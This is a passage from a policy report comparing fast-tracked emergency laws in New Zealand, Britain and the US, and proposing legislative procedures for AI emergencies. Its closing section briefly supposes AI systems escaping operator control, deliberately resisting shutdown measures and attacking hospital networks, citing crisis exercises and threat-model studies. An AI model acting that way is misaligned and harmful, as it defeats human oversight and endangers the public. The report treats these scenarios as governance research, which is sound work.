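Most of the emergency documents are still classified, so outsiders cannot examine them as Armstrong's committee examined the detention bills. A 1955 civil defense exercise suggests how a president might have chosen between the bills and the orders. During a simulated attack on dozens of cities, President Eisenhower surprised his officials by declaring imaginary martial law across the country without waiting for Congress to vote. Henley's worry about the Home Secretary applies here too, since a president who already has a signed order has little reason to wait for a bill.

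## New Zealand's earthquake law of 2010 and gun law of 2019

New Zealand's Parliament has a single chamber, so no second house can slow down a rushed bill. In September 2010, with every party in favor, it took one day to pass a law on recovering from an earthquake near Christchurch. In April 2019, after a gunman had murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, it took nine days to ban most semi-automatic guns. The earthquake law let ministers change almost any statute by order. The gun law set out most of the new rules itself, and ministers used an older Act to restrict sales while Parliament considered the bill.

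### The urgency procedure

A New Zealand bill has three readings, with waits between them. After the first reading it normally goes to a select committee, which usually has six months to examine it. Anyone can send a written submission to the committee, which also hears some people in public.

A government can remove the waits by moving a motion for "urgency", which needs only a simple majority. Members then sit for longer hours and can take a bill through every stage in one sitting (McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee, *‘Urgent’ Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives*, 2012). If the motion covers both the first and second readings, the bill never reaches a committee. To keep the House sitting through the night, a government needs "extraordinary urgency", and the Speaker must agree that the business justifies it. Ordinary urgency doesn't need the Speaker's agreement, even when the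 bill skips the committee.

Between 1987 and 2010, governments used urgency for at least one stage of 830 bills, often just to get more debating time. McLeay and colleagues worried more about the 88 times a bill skipped the committee, and looked closely at the 55 they had found from 1996 onward. They could identify a reason for 19, such as an unexpected event, a mistake in existing law or a risk that people would profit from advance notice. Another nine were tax measures, which governments traditionally rush. McLeay and colleagues found no such reason for the remaining 27, one of which replaced Canterbury's elected regional council with appointed commissioners in 2010. Their list omits the earthquake law, so the true total is probably a little higher.

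They did not claim that rushed laws usually turn out worse, which would have taken much more research to establish. But people they interviewed blamed haste for faults in specific bills.

How often a government used urgency depended partly on whether it needed other parties' support. A Labour government with a majority of its own used it for 72% of the bills introduced between 1987 and 1990. New Zealand switched to proportional representation in 1996, and governments then needed the support of smaller parties, which could object in private before a motion reached the House. They didn't always object, and the share was still 55% in the first parliament under the new system. Between 2005 and 2008 it was 28%.

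In 2011 Parliament began requiring ministers to give more specific reasons for urgency, and let the House schedule extra hours without using urgency. The share of bills that went through all their stages at once then fell from 10% to 3%, according to parliamentary figures in The Spinoff's *Concern as number of laws rushed through parliament surges*. By July 2026 it had reached 17.4%, the highest since the figures began in 2008. Geoffrey Palmer, a former Labour prime minister, said urgency had become "an instrument of convenience rather than of necessity". Louise Upston, the Leader of the House, replied that all but ten of the bills that skipped the committee were related to the Budget or came from the government's first 100 days.

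Members of Parliament have rejected stronger limits. In 2011 the committee that reviews Parliament's rules refused to require the Speaker's approval for each bill that skips a select committee, because it thought this would politicize the Speaker's role. It also rejected a Green Party proposal to give every such bill three to five sitting days in committee. Interest.co.nz reported that it later turned down an automatic review of laws passed under urgency.

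The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties wants urgency to require a 70% majority, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Faster is not better*. That threshold might stop a government from rushing its ordinary program, but it would not have stopped the earthquake law, which nobody opposed.

### The earthquake Act of 2010

The magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck on September 4, 2010. Parliament introduced, debated and passed the government's bill on September 14, according to the Library of Congress' *Henry VIII is Alive and Well and Living in New Zealand* (2010). The title refers to the law's Henry VIII power.

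Section 6 of the *Canterbury Earthquake Response and Recovery Act 2010* allowed the government to make any provision by order that was "reasonably necessary or expedient" for the Act's purposes. One purpose was to relax rules that might divert resources from the recovery or that people could not reasonably follow after the earthquake. An order could modify or extend any provision of any statute, or exempt people from it. The Act gave about 20 examples, including the laws on building, public health, roads and social security, but did not limit ministers to them.

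The minister responsible for a statute recommended the order to change it, and Parliament did not have to vote first. The order had the same force as the Act and could apply from the day of the earthquake.

Ministers could not use an order to override requirements in a few constitutional laws, including the Electoral Act and the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act, or to weaken the rules on releasing people from detention. The House could cancel an order afterward, and all orders would expire by April 1, 2012.

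The courts had a much smaller role. A minister's recommendation could not be "challenged, reviewed, quashed, or called into question in any court". The US Treasury asked for a similar clause in its 2008 bank rescue, and Congress refused. New Zealand's Parliament also barred judges from striking down an order because it contradicted another Act. A judge might still have struck down an order that had nothing to do with the earthquake, because the ban on court challenges covered only the recommendation. But a minister's view of what the recovery needed would have been very hard to challenge.

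People who acted in good faith under an order were not liable for the results, and the Act gave nobody a right to compensation.

A seven-member commission was supposed to advise ministers, who had to consult it "if practicable". Three members were local mayors. Ministers appointed the other four and could remove them at any time. One of the four had to be a commissioner from the body that had replaced the elected regional council earlier that year.

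#### The scholars' letter

Twenty-seven constitutional scholars soon published an open letter against the Act. They came from all six of New Zealand's law schools and from universities abroad, according to Pundit's *An open letter to New Zealand's people and their Parliament*. In the text printed by the NZ Herald, they called the Act "an extraordinarily broad transfer of lawmaking power" to the executive, with minimal constraints on its use.

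The scholars argued that even well-meant measures can have unintended consequences without formal oversight, and that members had given up basic principles too readily "in the name of expediency" (New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties' *Constitutional lawyers reject the special powers Earthquake Act*). They did not accuse ministers of bad faith, and they hoped members would reconsider. Even a select committee that sat for only two days could have heard the same argument before the vote.

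#### What ministers did with the power

On September 16, two days after Parliament passed the Act, the government made at least three orders. One concerned the Resource Management Act, which governs planning and land use (New Zealand Government's *Canterbury Earthquake (Resource Management Act) Order 2010* (2010)). Two others concerned the laws on local government and civil defense. The civil defense order expired that November, and the local government order expired at the end of 2011.

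Another order freed Christchurch's city council from liability over land information memorandums, the reports buyers use to check a property. NBR, a business newspaper, reported that the council could not reach records held in a storage company's damaged offices. The council plainly needed some relief, but the order left buyers and sellers with more of the risk. A man who worked on property settlements was surprised to learn of it.

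Parliament could probably have granted a narrower power in 2010. The Act listed planning and local government law as examples of what could be changed, so officials already knew some of the statutes they would need to change. It could have covered only the statutes it named, and ministers could have asked Parliament to add others later. That would have been easy, since Parliament could pass a law in a day without a single vote against.

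The counterargument is that nobody yet knew what the recovery would require. Officials had asked local councils which legal changes they wanted, but the answers were unfocused. Aftershocks also followed, and one killed 185 people in Christchurch on February 22, 2011.

#### A longer law in 2011

In April 2011 Parliament replaced the Act with the Canterbury Earthquake Recovery Act 2011. The new law created a panel to review draft orders, which addressed part of the scholars' criticism. It also kept the existing orders in force and confirmed that everything done under them was valid.

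The first Act was due to expire by April 2012, but Parliament replaced it a year early, after the damage had become much worse. The new Act kept the power to change statutes by order until April 2016, so the first Act's sunset clause never left ministers without that power.

### The gun ban of 2019

#### An order to stop sales

The attack on the mosques took place on Friday, March 15, 2019. The following Thursday, the government made an order under the Arms Act 1983 that moved many more semi-automatic guns into the Act's existing category of "military-style semi-automatics". People needed special police approval to buy guns in that category, so an ordinary gun license was no longer enough.

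Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a full ban the same day. Without the order, her announcement might have set off a rush to buy guns while Parliament decided which ones to ban permanently, how to collect them and how to punish people who kept them.

The order therefore worked as an interim power, because it did one narrow thing and Parliament voted on the permanent rules less than three weeks later. The US order against two AI models in June 2026 also relied on an older statute, but it had no end date, and officials did not ask Congress for a vote.

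#### Nine days in Parliament

Ministers introduced the bill on April 1. The next day Chris Hipkins, then Leader of the House, asked members for "leave" to take it quickly, which any member could have refused. David Seymour, the ACT party's only member, wanted to object but was outside talking to reporters, so leave was granted. The government didn't need urgency, though it had the votes to use it if Seymour had objected.

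The bill passed its first reading by 119 votes to 1, with Seymour against. The select committee then had seven days to consider it. Hipkins said a committee would normally spend four to six months on a bill, according to *Are gun laws being unnecessarily rushed?* (Edwards, 2019).

The committee took advice from officials on Tuesday evening, soon after the first reading. It closed public submissions that week and heard the public on only one day (TVNZ's *MPs hear different views on gun law reform*). It received 13,062 submissions and heard 22 people or groups in person. About 60% of the submissions supported the bill and 26% opposed it, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Select committee recommends passage of arms control bill*.

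#### What a week of scrutiny caught

The committee found at least one drafting error. The bill would have required a permit to import any part of a restricted airgun, which the committee believed was unintended. It also recommended a narrow exemption for professional pest controllers and temporary relief for manufacturers and exporters. It had no time to put these changes into the bill, so it expected the police minister, Stuart Nash, to propose them to the House.

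The New Zealand Bar Association's *Submission on Arms (Prohibited Firearms, Magazines, and Parts) Amendment Bill* supported the ban but listed several flaws in the bill. For example, the definition of "semi-automatic" was not precise enough, and the bill exempted "bona fide" collectors without clearly defining them. The Association also warned that the lack of an amnesty from prosecution would discourage people from handing in their guns.

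The committee made some choices about policy, such as refusing to exempt shooting competitions. It also kept a clause that let future governments change the definition of a banned weapon without Parliament's approval, the NZ Herald reported. So the gun law contained a power like the one in the earthquake Act, but limited to a single subject.

Parliament passed the bill on April 10, 26 days after the attack, again by 119 to 1 (RNZ's *Firearms Amendment Bill passes final reading in Parliament* (2019)). ACT opposed the rush, citing the Law Society's warning that it was likely to produce bad law. But the Law Society's president-elect, Tiana Epati, told the committee that swift action was right, and that Parliament could have allowed a more realistic but still short period for public comment (New Zealand Law Society's *Law Society submits on Arms amendment bill*).

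Epati's point is hard to rebut, because the March order had already stopped most new sales. Waiting carried some risk, since people who owned the guns still had them. But the new law gave owners months to hand them in, eventually until December 20, so another week or two in committee would have made little difference.

#### Repairs and a rewrite

Ministers soon needed to change the April law. They introduced a second gun bill later in 2019, and in November Nash proposed amendments to it, partly to help the April law achieve its aims. The amendments included changes to the rules on prohibited guns and the amnesty. The committee received 3,527 submissions on the second bill and heard 318 people or groups, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Select committee recommends Arms Legislation Bill*. That was about one in 11 of those who wrote in, compared with one in 600 in April.

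Parliament passed the second law in June 2020. It created a gun register, which a judge had recommended in the 1990s but governments had failed to set up (Scoop's *A New Firearms System Focused On Safety*). The Auditor-General pointed out in a 2020 review of the government's buyback program that, without a register, nobody could say what share of the banned guns had been handed in.

In December 2025 Nicole McKee, a minister from the ACT party, introduced a bill to replace the Arms Act. She told members that earlier changes had been "rushed through in moments of political panic" (Scoop's *Arms Bill*). Her bill spent more than six months in committee and became law on August 5, 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Firearms reform*.

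But her bill did not bring back military-style semi-automatics. The opposition Labour Party said it had forced her to drop the idea (Scoop's *Labour Forces Govt To Back Down On Firearms Overhaul*). Parliament therefore kept its main decision of April 2019 even when a critic of rushed gun laws was in charge of the rewrite. Mostly the details needed repair, and a longer committee stage would have helped with those.

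### Why the two laws differed

| | Earthquake Act, 2010 | Gun law, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to the final vote | 10 days | 26 days |
| From introduction to the final vote | Same day | 9 days |
| Select committee | None | 7 days |
| Votes against | None | 1 |
| What ministers could change by order | Almost any statute | The definition of banned weapons |
| Expiry date | April 1, 2012, at the latest | None |

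The earthquake Act had the better sunset clause, but Parliament had more control over the gun law, because members knew what they were banning when they voted in 2019, whereas in 2010 they could not know which statutes ministers would change.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the members of Parliament who passed the 2010 law. Parliament can ban a type of gun with a single rule, but rebuilding a city takes hundreds of small decisions, and passing a separate bill for each would have been impractical. An AI emergency could resemble either case. Shutting down one dangerous model is a single decision, but helping hospitals recover after the model has attacked their networks might involve many statutes and months of work.

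Even so, Parliament could have gained time in 2010 with a temporary measure, as ministers did in 2019. It could have let ministers suspend a few named statutes for a month, which would have covered the most urgent work while a committee examined the wider power. The scholars would then have given evidence on a bill instead of asking Parliament to reconsider an Act.

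## What the cases show about speed, scrutiny and power

Eight of the laws described so far took effect between 7 and 100 days after the event that prompted them. The tables below leave out the trade agreements, which did not respond to an emergency, and the American AI bills of 2026, which did not pass. The New Zealand counts end at the final vote, and the bank rescue count starts at the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers.

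| Law | Days from trigger to law | Time to read before an early vote | Evidence from outsiders | What members changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force authorization, US, 2001 | 7 | Hours | None | Dropped a power to fight all future terrorism |
| Patriot Act, US, 2001 | 45 | A morning | Little | Added an expiry date for some powers |
| Bank rescue, US, 2008 | 18 | About a day | Mostly outside Congress | Added installments, overseers and court review |
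| Asset freezing, UK, 2010 | 14 | A weekend | None | Little or nothing |
| Earthquake Act, New Zealand, 2010 | 10 | Less than a day | None | Little or nothing |
| Data retention, UK, 2014 | 100 | A day | None | Party leaders had already agreed on an expiry date and a review |
| Gun law, New Zealand, 2019 | 26 | A day | 13,062 submissions, 22 heard in person | Committee recommended small fixes |
| Steel Act, UK, 2025 | 16 | 90 minutes | None | Nothing, but ministers promised updates |

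| Law | Power it gave the executive | Expiry date | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force authorization | Force against anyone the president links to the attacks | None | Court limits in 2006 |
| Patriot Act | Wider surveillance | End of 2005, for 16 provisions | New limits in 2006 and 2015 |
| Bank rescue | $700 billion for almost any financial asset | End of 2009, extendable to October 2010 | Tighter limits on pay in 2009 |
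| Asset freezing | Existing powers only | End of 2010 | Permanent Act with stricter tests |
| Earthquake Act | Changes to almost any statute | April 2012 | Review panel in 2011, but the power continued |
| Data retention | Orders to keep communications records | End of 2016 | Court ruling in 2015, new Act in 2016 |
| Gun law | Changes to the definition of a banned weapon | None | Second gun law in 2020 |
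| Steel Act | Control of any steelworks in England at risk of closing | None | Nationalization Act in 2026 |

### Are legislatures too slow?

In all five British and New Zealand cases, ministers took longer to introduce a bill than Parliament took to pass it. The British government spent 97 days preparing the data retention bill, which Parliament passed in four. New Zealand's ministers introduced the gun bill 17 days after the attack, and Parliament passed it nine days later.

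In the American cases, Congress spent longer on each proposal than the administration took to send it. Congress received a draft of the force authorization after one day and spent two days on it. It received the bank rescue plan after five days and spent 13 on it, and it received the Patriot Act proposals after eight days and spent 36 on them.

Ministers at Westminster can settle most disagreements within their own party before they introduce a bill. A president has to win over members of Congress afterward, in public, so more of the arguing counts as legislative delay. In both systems, reaching agreement seems to take longer than the formal stages. The force authorization, the fastest of the eight laws, passed with 518 votes for and one against across both chambers. In 2020, with no recent attack, the two chambers could not agree on how to renew surveillance powers that both had voted to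 keep in some form.

The tables include only bills that passed, so they make legislatures look quicker than they are. Even the fastest of these legislatures took three days to vote, whereas the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply in June 2026. If its members agree, a legislature can act fast enough for a crisis that lasts weeks, but it probably won't act within the first hours.

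### Does haste make bad law?

Researchers have hardly tested whether laws passed quickly are worse. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) found little evidence on whether the laws Congress passes after a shock are systematically good or bad. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism found that 11.2% of the state's legislation over two decades passed within 48 days, rising to 26% in Governor Scott Walker's first session. Four experts on legislation told the center they knew of no similar analysis elsewhere. The analysis did not examine whether the fast laws were any worse.

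The closest large study, Brenner and Fazekas's *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift* (2021), examined preparation rather than speed. It followed more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012. It recorded whether officials had written an impact assessment, which estimates a proposed law's costs and benefits, and how soon and how often legislators amended the law. Legislators were less likely to amend laws that had an assessment. The predicted difference was largest when seats in parliament and the government's ideology had shifted, though its size varied between countries.

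This matters for fast-tracking because officials in a hurry may not finish the assessment before the vote, as happened with the Steel Act. But Brenner and Fazekas describe an association, not a cause. Officials may write assessments mainly for bills they had time to prepare well in other ways.

The time a bill spends in parliament is hard to interpret. More time in parliament gives more people a chance to find mistakes, which should lead to fewer amendments later. But a bill may also take a long time because it is controversial, in which case its opponents may rewrite it when they win power.

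Emergencies make the comparison harder still, because they produce both haste and difficult problems. Suppose a parliament rushes ten bills on terrorism and bank failures and takes a year over ten bills on school inspections. If it later amends six of the rushed bills and two of the others, haste may be to blame, or terrorism and bank failures may be harder to legislate for. Counting amendments is also a crude way to measure quality, since it would rank the 2001 force authorization among the most successful laws in the tables only because Congress has never amended it.

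A fairer test would compare a rushed law with a slower law on the same problem. There are a few such pairs among the cases, and they point in different directions:

- Britain's High Court found the same two faults in the hurried data retention Act of 2014 and in its much slower replacement.
- The Patriot Act got better during the two weeks after the House's hurried first vote.
- New Zealand's slower rewrites changed details of its gun law but kept the ban itself.

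Haste probably harms a law's details more than its main decision, but the details of an emergency power include who can use it and for how long.

### Can an expiry date make up for haste?

Gersen thinks Congress should normally make laws about newly recognized risks temporary. He expects that by the time a law comes up for renewal, members will know more and fear will have faded, since people tend to overestimate a danger they have just seen. He also thinks lobbyists have more reason to be honest if they know they will have to ask again.

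He tested these ideas on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, with mixed results. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, stopped covering terrorism. Congress agreed to share the losses from any attack in the next three years, but the reinsurance market had largely recovered by the time it passed the law.

Insurers had told Congress that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure, unlike hurricanes and earthquakes. But private companies had not consistently insured natural disasters without government help in the previous 50 years, and insurers had sought a similar federal guarantee for disasters in three earlier Congresses. The prospect of having to seek renewal had not made insurers candid, which Gersen calls "something of an embarrassment" for that part of his theory. When the law came up for renewal in 2005, Congress did reduce the government's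 role somewhat and set another expiry date.

Kysar (2011), a critic of temporary laws, argues that expiry dates tend not to give legislators better information or more flexibility. The Patriot Act's history supports her argument, because Congress renewed the power to collect business records several times before the public learned how the government was using it. Gersen himself admits that legislators may take less care over a law they expect to revisit.

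An expiry date also requires people who want to keep a power to find the votes for it, whether or not better information has become available. In the first Congress, during a debate over import duties, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date the president or a single chamber could block a law's repeal. The force authorization has lasted for 25 years in this way.

How much that helps depends on what would happen if the law lapsed. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on which permanent policy would return when a temporary law expired, and on whether key legislators could accept it. When the surveillance powers lapsed in 2020, the government went back to the narrower rules of October 2001, which enough members could evidently tolerate. If letting an AI law lapse would put a dangerous model back on the market, members might renew the law almost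 regardless of what else it contained.

*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by Quandt, summarizes a 2025 study of these laws in American states. The laws worked best when legislators had to choose to renew them and the threat of expiry was credible. Where renewal had become a habit, the expiry dates were mostly symbolic.

Expiry dates might also help a bill pass, because opponents know they will get a second chance. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this on 1,639 American adults. Each person read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of Medicaid patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the law had no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation, and whether it leaned liberal, conservative or neither.

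Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were ordinary adults considering ordinary policies in the fall of 2019, so legislators in an emergency may behave differently. Underhill and Ayres cite research on Congress by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel suggesting that bills with expiry dates are more likely to pass. In 2014, British party leaders made a bargain to pass a data retention law with an expiry date.

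### Does a fast vote avoid delegation?

In five of the eight cases, the legislature gave the executive a broad new power. The exceptions were the asset-freezing Act, the gun law and, less clearly, the data retention Act, which mostly restored an old duty.

Whether legislators knew what they wanted done seems to explain the difference better than speed does. The British Parliament passed its narrow asset-freezing Act two weeks after the court ruling, while Congress took more than six weeks to pass the much broader Patriot Act. Legislators knew they wanted to keep existing asset freezes in force or to ban a type of gun, but they did not know which organizations the president would have to fight or which statutes would get in the way of rebuilding Christchurch.

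The Steel Act doesn't fit this explanation. Members knew which steelworks they had come to save, but ministers asked for a power over the whole industry and got it. So a legislature can grant more power than the emergency requires, even when the problem is simple.

#### Posner and Vermeule's theory

Posner and Vermeule argue in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that broad delegation in a crisis is practically inevitable. They draw on Carl Schmitt, an early twentieth-century German legal theorist who thought that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a modern crisis. They reject what they call the Madisonian view, that the executive needs authorization after public debate or can at most act until Congress meets.

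They think legislatures face a dilemma. Before a crisis, members don't know who will gain or lose from an emergency law, so they could write a fairly impartial one. But for the same reason, nobody is eager to spend scarce time on it. Once the crisis begins, members want to act but can't manage fast-moving events through committees and votes in two chambers.

In a crisis, officials tend to act first under whatever old statute they can find, and the executive then asks for new powers. Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy, and in 2008 officials relied on a 1932 law to rescue the insurer AIG. The executive's proposal for new powers becomes the starting point because doing nothing looks unacceptable and nobody has agreed on an alternative. Leaders in Congress also fear that the public will blame them for obstruction.

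Posner and Vermeule think a president who needs a law more urgently than members of Congress do has to make concessions, however little time there is. Congress pushed back substantially on what the Bush administration asked for in 2001 and 2008, but the administration still gained a great deal of power compared with the law before each crisis. How much Congress achieved therefore depends on whether the final laws are compared with the administration's requests or with the earlier law.

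Vermeule (2008) found a similar pattern in Britain. After bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, ministers asked Parliament to let police hold terrorist suspects for 90 days without charge. The Commons refused by 322 votes to 291, a real defeat for the government, but then agreed to 28 days, twice the existing limit.

The theory is hard to test because it depends on what counts as a change "at the margins". Posner and Vermeule do say it would have been refuted if Congress had rejected the bank rescue altogether, handled the purchases through its own committees, or responded to September 11 by restricting the president's power in future emergencies. But the House did reject the first bank bill, and they treat this as part of the bargaining because a similar bill passed four days later. They also drew the theory from two crises that fit it well.

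New Zealand's gun law fits Posner and Vermeule's argument less well, because Parliament wrote most of the rules itself. They could reply that a ban needs little management, and that ministers still acted first, under an old statute.

The American AI order of June 2026 closely matched the first stage, including the strained use of an export law. But Congress had not granted broad new powers by December. Perhaps it can refuse after all, or perhaps members felt little pressure because the controls had ended after 18 days.

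If legal limits do so little in a crisis, something else has to restrain the executive, and Posner and Vermeule point to politics. They think Bush deferred more to Congress in 2008 than in 2001 because he had lost popularity and credibility. According to the New Rambler Review's *Review of To the Edge*, Philip Wallach agrees in his book on the financial crisis that officials improvised their legal authority in 2008 and often thought about legitimacy later. But he observes that no charismatic leader claiming to speak for the whole people emerged as a result.

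#### Emergency government by ordinary statute

Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The law of the exception*, focus more on the legal form of emergency powers than on how much power legislatures hand over. They distinguish an executive model, which goes back to the Roman dictatorship and in which a constitution lets someone suspend normal rules for a time, from a legislative model, in which the legislature passes ordinary statutes that give the executive special, temporary powers. They observe that established democracies have mostly used the legislative model in recent decades, even when their constitutions contained emergency clauses. *Constitutional Designs of Emergency Provisions* compares the two models on points such as who can declare an emergency, who uses the powers and who decides when normal rules return.

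All eight laws in the tables belong to the legislative model. Its advantage is that the constitution stays in force and courts can keep working. For example, British judges could rule against the data retention Act because Parliament had not suspended the law they were applying.

When a special power is in an ordinary statute, nothing marks the end of the emergency, so the power can gradually become a normal one, as happened with much of Britain's "temporary" anti-terrorism law of 1974. But a formal declaration doesn't reliably prevent this. American presidents have renewed declared emergencies for years under the National Emergencies Act, with little discussion in Congress. An ordinary statute can at least include an expiry date.

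#### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposes making emergency powers steadily harder to renew so that they end. After a major terrorist attack, the president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress met and voted. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, and the president would have to give those committees all the documents.

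Under Ackerman's rules, 21 senators or 88 House members could end the emergency six months after the first vote, if every member voted. In the 2008 bank rescue, by contrast, 34 senators could have kept the money flowing by sustaining a veto. Ackerman's rules would have restrained nobody in September 2001, when nearly every member voted with the president, but they would have begun to matter once that agreement ended.

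Vermeule argues in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that the plan undermines itself, because members who are too frightened or passive to restrain a president are unlikely to adopt rules that would force them to, or to follow such rules in a crisis. The record supports him. Posner and Vermeule find that Congress mostly failed to enforce the several laws it passed after Watergate to control presidents in emergencies. The House also set aside its own deadlines in 2008 and 2025 when its majority didn't want a vote.

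But the Watergate laws also show that Congress sometimes adopts such rules, usually when the public is angry at a president. A majority that later wanted to abandon Ackerman's rules would have to do so openly, which might embarrass its members but would not stop them if they were determined.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object for almost the opposite reason. They distrust any plan to set aside the ordinary Constitution in an emergency, even temporarily. Ackerman's plan would relax basic rights by letting the government detain suspects for weeks on less evidence than usual. Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, defends this as the lesser danger. He fears that without a limited emergency regime, a series of attacks could lead to the permanent and widespread destruction of fundamental rights.

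Much of his plan could work without relaxing any rights. For example, a legislature could require a larger majority each time it renews a power to shut down AI models, without changing the powers of the courts. It would then have to decide how large a minority should be able to put a banned model back on the market by blocking renewal.

### What a vote adds when nobody has time to read

Members who get a bill an hour before the debate cannot judge it clause by clause. Most will follow their party leaders or the few colleagues who have worked on it. In effect, they are voting on whether they trust the government with the power it wants. That is much weaker than proper scrutiny, but it is more than an order signed in private receives.

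To win the vote, ministers have to explain in public why they need the power, and their opponents can question them. Peers got answers and a promise of updates during the steel debate, whereas Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter of June 2026. Public explanations are less useful when the key evidence is secret, or when explaining the danger would frighten people enough to do damage, as Treasury officials worried in 2008.

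A recorded vote also makes members responsible for the result. Alexander Hamilton made this argument in 1787 for the constitutional rule that Congress cannot fund an army for more than two years at a time. He wanted members to decide regularly "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". Many members would rather avoid that responsibility. According to Posner and Vermeule, the Republican Paul Ryan said after the House rejected the first bank bill that his colleagues had most wanted it to pass while they voted against it. So many members tried this that the bill failed.

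A legislature can also reject a bill, and that possibility can change the bill even if it passes, as with the force authorization. Governments rarely lose outright, though, and Posner and Vermeule would say this is because members cannot risk doing nothing.

How long members can spend scrutinising a bill depends partly on what will happen while they deliberate. New Zealand's order against gun sales gave Parliament some time in 2019, but British members had no such time in April 2025 because the furnaces at Scunthorpe were at risk of going cold.

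## How a fast-track procedure for AI emergencies could work

A vote can help only in an emergency that lasts longer than the vote takes. A model attacking hospitals could do most of its damage in an afternoon, but governments might have months to halt a risky kind of training.

### How much time an emergency allows

| Time available | Example | What a legislature can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | A model acts outside its operator's control | Require automatic cut-offs in advance, and vote on any order afterward |
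| Days | Testers find a dangerous capability in a released model | Vote within about a week, while an interim order holds |
| Weeks or months | Governments want to halt a kind of training | Pass a stopgap Act after committee hearings |

#### Minutes to hours

Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI system could escape control faster than people can decide what to do. For example, many AI agents competing for money or electricity might use it up before anyone could step in. For accidents like this, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. But a system that deliberately resists control would adapt to each measure, so officials would have to escalate step by step, and someone would have to authorize the steps.

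Legislators can't vote on an emergency shutdown while it is happening, but they can pass an ordinary law in advance that requires operators to install shutdown equipment. In June 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel complained that there was "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data center, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He had proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill to give ministers that power as a last resort. Data centers would have to install the equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, Computer Weekly reported. The amendment's text, published by the campaign group ControlAI in *Kill switch amendment*, also mentions secure communication channels. These details matter as much as the legal power, because an order achieves nothing if the data center can't receive it or carry it out.

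Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model or mobilizing agencies, and rated 13 of them against a set of scenarios. They judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 in time, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 at once. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and call the numbers illustrative. But if the ratings are roughly right, a law passed in three days could authorize officials to do things they have no means of doing.

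#### Days

A fast vote is best suited to a danger that officials can hold off for a few days. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 lasted 18 days, which would have given Congress time to vote.

Voting too early is also risky. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four crisis exercises at the research organization RAND, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source, and learned about a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The designers chose that interval, so it doesn't show how long a real investigation would take. But participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Legislators who voted on the second day of such a crisis might authorize the wrong response.

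#### Weeks or months

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a slower emergency. Two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable, and the one that is behind secretly continues. The leading country can stay ahead only if

*D* + *ℓ* < *T*,

where *D* is the time it takes to detect the cheating, *ℓ* the time it takes to respond, and *T* the time the rival needs to catch up. The agreement might also expire first, which would free the leader to restart. If detection took six months and catching up took eight, the leader would have two months to respond, including any vote.

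Two months is enough for committee hearings, which legislators would need in order to define the kind of training the law bans. A careless definition could ban harmless research or miss dangerous training.

### A lawful substitute for the legislative veto

Congress once had a simple way to let officials act fast while keeping control over them. Starting in 1932, it wrote "legislative vetoes" into hundreds of statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). Some let a single chamber cancel an executive decision without the president's approval. The original National Emergencies Act let both chambers together end an emergency, also without the president's approval, according to Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026).

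The Supreme Court ended the practice in 1983. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States. The House voted to overturn that decision. The Court held that the House's vote changed Chadha's legal rights and therefore amounted to legislation, which has to pass both chambers and go to the president.

Courts then generally struck out the vetoes and left the rest of each statute in place. Presidents kept powers that Congress had often granted in exchange for those vetoes. A statute on AI emergencies could guard against this by ending the executive's power if a court strikes down the requirement for a vote.

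Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, suggested a substitute for the legislative veto in *The Legislative Veto after Chadha* (1984). An executive decision could depend on a confirming statute, with fast-track rules to guarantee a prompt vote on it. If either chamber voted no, the decision would fail, much as it did under the old veto, but this would be constitutional because Congress would only have declined to pass a law. *Spinning the Legislative Veto*, a reply to Breyer's lecture, described the approach as a way around the *Chadha* decision for those determined enough. Breyer himself doubted that reviving the veto was desirable.

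#### Approval before or after the decision

The U.S. Senate's *REINS Act* would apply the same idea to major regulations, which could not take effect unless Congress approved them within 70 session days. The House passed a version by 221 votes to 210 in June 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *REINS Act*, but it did not become law. The bill's emergency exception is a better precedent for dealing with a model that is already attacking hospitals, because it would let the president put a rule into effect for one 90-day period without waiting for approval, according to PRIA, a website that analyzes bills.

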